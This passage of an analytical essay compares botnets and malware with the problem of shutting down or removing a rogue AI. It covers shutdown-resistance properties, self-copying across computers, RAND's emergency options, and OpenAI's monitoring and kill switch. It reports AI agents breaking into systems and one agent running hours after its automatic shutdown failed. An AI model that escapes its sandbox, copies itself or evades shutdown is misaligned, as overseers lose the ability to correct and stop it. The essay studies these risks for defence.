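| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices the danger in time | Spies had access to Barracuda's gateways for seven months |
| Robustness | No single part is essential | Mozi has no command server for police to seize |
| Dependence | Shutting the system down hurts people who rely on it | Quarantine left some Dutch customers unable to work |
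| Defence | The system or its operators resist | Barracuda's intruders changed their malware within about a day |
| Expansionism | The system copies itself or grows | Conficker spread to millions of computers |

Enough of any one of the six can make a system very hard to unplug. Sourbut gives expansionism special attention because it tends to produce some of the others. A system that copies itself may grow unnoticed at first and then spread very quickly, and the extra copies make it more robust.

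Engineers build in some of these properties deliberately. They try to design online services to survive any single failure, such as someone pulling out a power cable. Running an AI service in several data centres makes it both more reliable for customers and harder to stop in an emergency. Sourbut is unsure what anyone could do about this.

Sourbut's essay mostly leaves aside whether an AI would have an incentive to prevent people from switching it off. Researchers have long argued that it often would, because a system pursuing almost any task will often do better if it keeps running. Conficker had no such incentive and still outlasted the people who ran it, so Sourbut has good reason to consider the practical obstacles to shutting a system down separately.

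Sourbut expected dependence on AI to cause problems soonest, partly because people might become emotionally attached to it. People who rely on a system also have reason to object to shutting it down, so it matters who makes that decision. National competition creates another reason to object. Condon reports that when OpenAI paused its training in September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. OpenAI could still stop its own models, but doing so would not stop other developers' models.

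### Removing an AI from many computers

The deep learning pioneer Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI system could copy itself to any number of computers it had access to, and that the copies could share what they learned. Removing it would be like cleaning up a botnet, except that the authorities would have to be much more thorough. Leaving 12,500 Mozi infections in place is tolerable, but leaving even one copy of a dangerous AI might not be if that copy could spread again.

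If a clean-up removes each of n copies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it removes them all is pⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of removing all, at 99% each | Chance of removing all, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

A clean-up with a 99.9% chance of removing each copy would probably still miss at least one out of 1,000. By comparison, the best result in the Dutch quarantine trial was 92%. The authorities could try again, but surviving copies could spread in the meantime. The chances of removing each copy would also not be independent, because a method that failed on one would probably fail on others like it.

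The table also shows how much the chance of removing every copy of an AI depends on the number of computers that could run it. Rohlf points out that large language models need specialised chips, which are much scarcer than home routers. DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, takes up about 400 gigabytes even when compressed and would not fit on a typical laptop. Copying it over a 100-megabit connection would take 400 × 8,000 ÷ 100 = 32,000 seconds, or almost nine hours. An owner is more likely to notice a download that long than Mirai's light scanning traffic. If only ten places could run a particular AI, the authorities would have a good chance of removing every copy.

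This objection is largely right about the biggest models. The devices that stay infected for years are mostly old computers, routers and video recorders, which could not run such a model. The objection is weaker for small models, since a programmer had the smallest version of LLaMA running on a laptop within days of the leak. Scarce hardware is also a safeguard only if someone notices its misuse. The July break-in started on OpenAI's own computers, which are presumably among the most closely watched in the world.

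Rohlf also argues that self-spreading programs have become less common because defenders respond faster, owners install patches sooner, and attackers would rather use a valuable flaw quietly than waste it on a conspicuous worm. This argument fits office computers better than home devices, as the Dysphoria botnet of about 296,000 machines shows. In 2024 he thought autonomous replication by AI was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no existing model was good enough at breaking into other systems. That forecast now looks weaker, because less than two years later an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. His point about hardware still holds, since a large model might break into a computer that couldn't run it. He was also right that an AI breaking out of its own sandbox was the more immediate concern.

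Rohlf suggests a possible safeguard: building models so that other computers can identify them or limit what they can do. It would work somewhat like the self-delete command that police used against PlugX. He acknowledges that someone who wanted to misuse a model could probably remove the safeguard or never include it, and that most security experts would normally consider such a hidden control a flaw.

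The cases are strong evidence that ordinary malware is hard to remove once it has spread, and the LLaMA leak suggests that model weights are too when people want to keep them. The cases are only weak evidence that an AI acting against its owners would be hard to remove, because none of them involved such an AI and it would need very different hardware from ordinary malware.

### Emergency measures against a spreading AI

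If prevention failed, governments would have few good options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, considers an AI that has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He assumes that it can survive without people to maintain its hardware. He looked for measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and on a global scale, and examined three:

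- Setting off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Buildings would shield many computers, and nobody can predict how many would fail. By Vermeer's rough estimate, it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack, and losing the power grid might hurt people more than it hurt the AI.
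- Shutting down the internet. It has few central points of failure, and the United States does not control many of the companies that would have to cooperate. A shutdown might slow the AI's spread but would not remove it, and people would have to coordinate the clean-up without the internet.
- Releasing other AI programs, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to find and delete it. A program that hunted the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. On the other hand, its makers could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computers.

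Vermeer finds that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He considers AI programs more promising than the other two but highly speculative. They resemble the vigilante programs that broke into insecure home devices to protect them. One of those, BrickerBot, showed how much damage such a program can do to the people it is meant to help. Vermeer recommends that governments plan a joint response before a crisis, and argues that prevention is essential because there are no good remedies.

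Vermeer chose an extreme scenario, so his conclusions have little bearing on smaller incidents. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be better whenever the authorities can identify specific targets.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. He argues that the possibility of the second kind calls for immediate investment in limiting what an AI could attack. In most of the device cases, regaining control was costly but possible. Someone could have cleaned every computer infected with Conficker, for example, but hardly anyone had enough reason to pay for it. Governments would have a much stronger reason to pay for removing a dangerous AI, so Conficker's long survival is a poor guide to how long such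 an AI would last.

A government would first have to work out what was happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. Finding this out can be difficult even at one site, as it was at the smaller Polish heating plant.

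### How quickly a company can stop its own model

Disconnecting a machine usually works if the owner knows which one to disconnect and can manage without it. AI companies should be better at this than households, since they have security staff and most large models run in data centres. When OpenAI needed to stop one of its agents on 20 September, its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

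OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added safeguards. It did not resume training the model involved and planned to start again with a new one, much as Barracuda replaced gateways it could not trust. This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and it told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the previous halt followed the July break-in, when OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

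On 18 November the company explained its new precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It does not yet trust alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm by itself during research. It therefore trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce. 日本時事新聞 lists three reasons why OpenAI is stricter at this stage:

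- The models have not finished the safety training and checks that they need before release.
- Researchers sometimes use them on a very large scale, as when 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.
- Models take huge numbers of actions during training without a person reviewing each one.

OpenAI has also built a central off switch, which it describes in *Control Room*. The switch stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if researchers haven't included a stop function in their own programs. If Control Room breaks down, the models it controls stop too, much as Galaxy 15's broadcasting equipment shut itself down in 2022.

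The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system triggers the shutdown. In September the alert and the employee's response took up to 18 minutes. If the employee had then decided almost at once to stop the agent, it might have run for about 20 minutes with the new switch, instead of nearly three hours. OpenAI's monitoring is also supposed to stop a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, which would save more time. An automatic shutdown failed in September, which is a reason to keep testing this one. OpenAI says it regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

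Control Room covers research work. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its employees use it for their ordinary jobs, with access to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because it now relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. Stopping a model during this use would prevent further damage but would not take back a document it had already posted or a key it had leaked, just as new gateways could not undo the theft of email from Barracuda's customers.

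### Using AI to repair security flaws

Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, predicted that AI systems would find and exploit flaws with unprecedented speed. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of hacking ability. The same skills could also make connected machines more secure. Rohlf argues that they will help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use them to find and fix flaws. OpenAI gives approved security experts access to more of these capabilities through a programme called Daybreak.

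*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper in which researchers consider it possible to protect critical infrastructure from a future superintelligence. Such protection, if it worked, would help whether the AI was acting by itself or a hostile government was using it.

Securing a machine takes more than finding a flaw and writing a patch, and in many of the cases another step failed. Many owners had not installed the patch for the flaw that Conficker used, and the makers of the KV routers had stopped issuing patches for them. AI could write a patch for an abandoned router, but the owner would still need a way to install it and a reason to trust it.

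Attackers do not have to wait for owners to act. The JDY botnet increased its scanning as soon as a new Fortinet flaw became public. Conficker appeared four weeks after Microsoft released its patch, which gave many people time to install the patch. If AI had let Conficker's creators finish the worm in a day, the patch would have protected few people besides those whose computers updated automatically.

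AI is therefore likely to help most where one company can fix the problem for every owner, as SharkNinja did for its vacuum cleaners. No single company can do that for Mozi's remaining routers and recorders, so somebody would have to update, replace or disconnect them one at a time.
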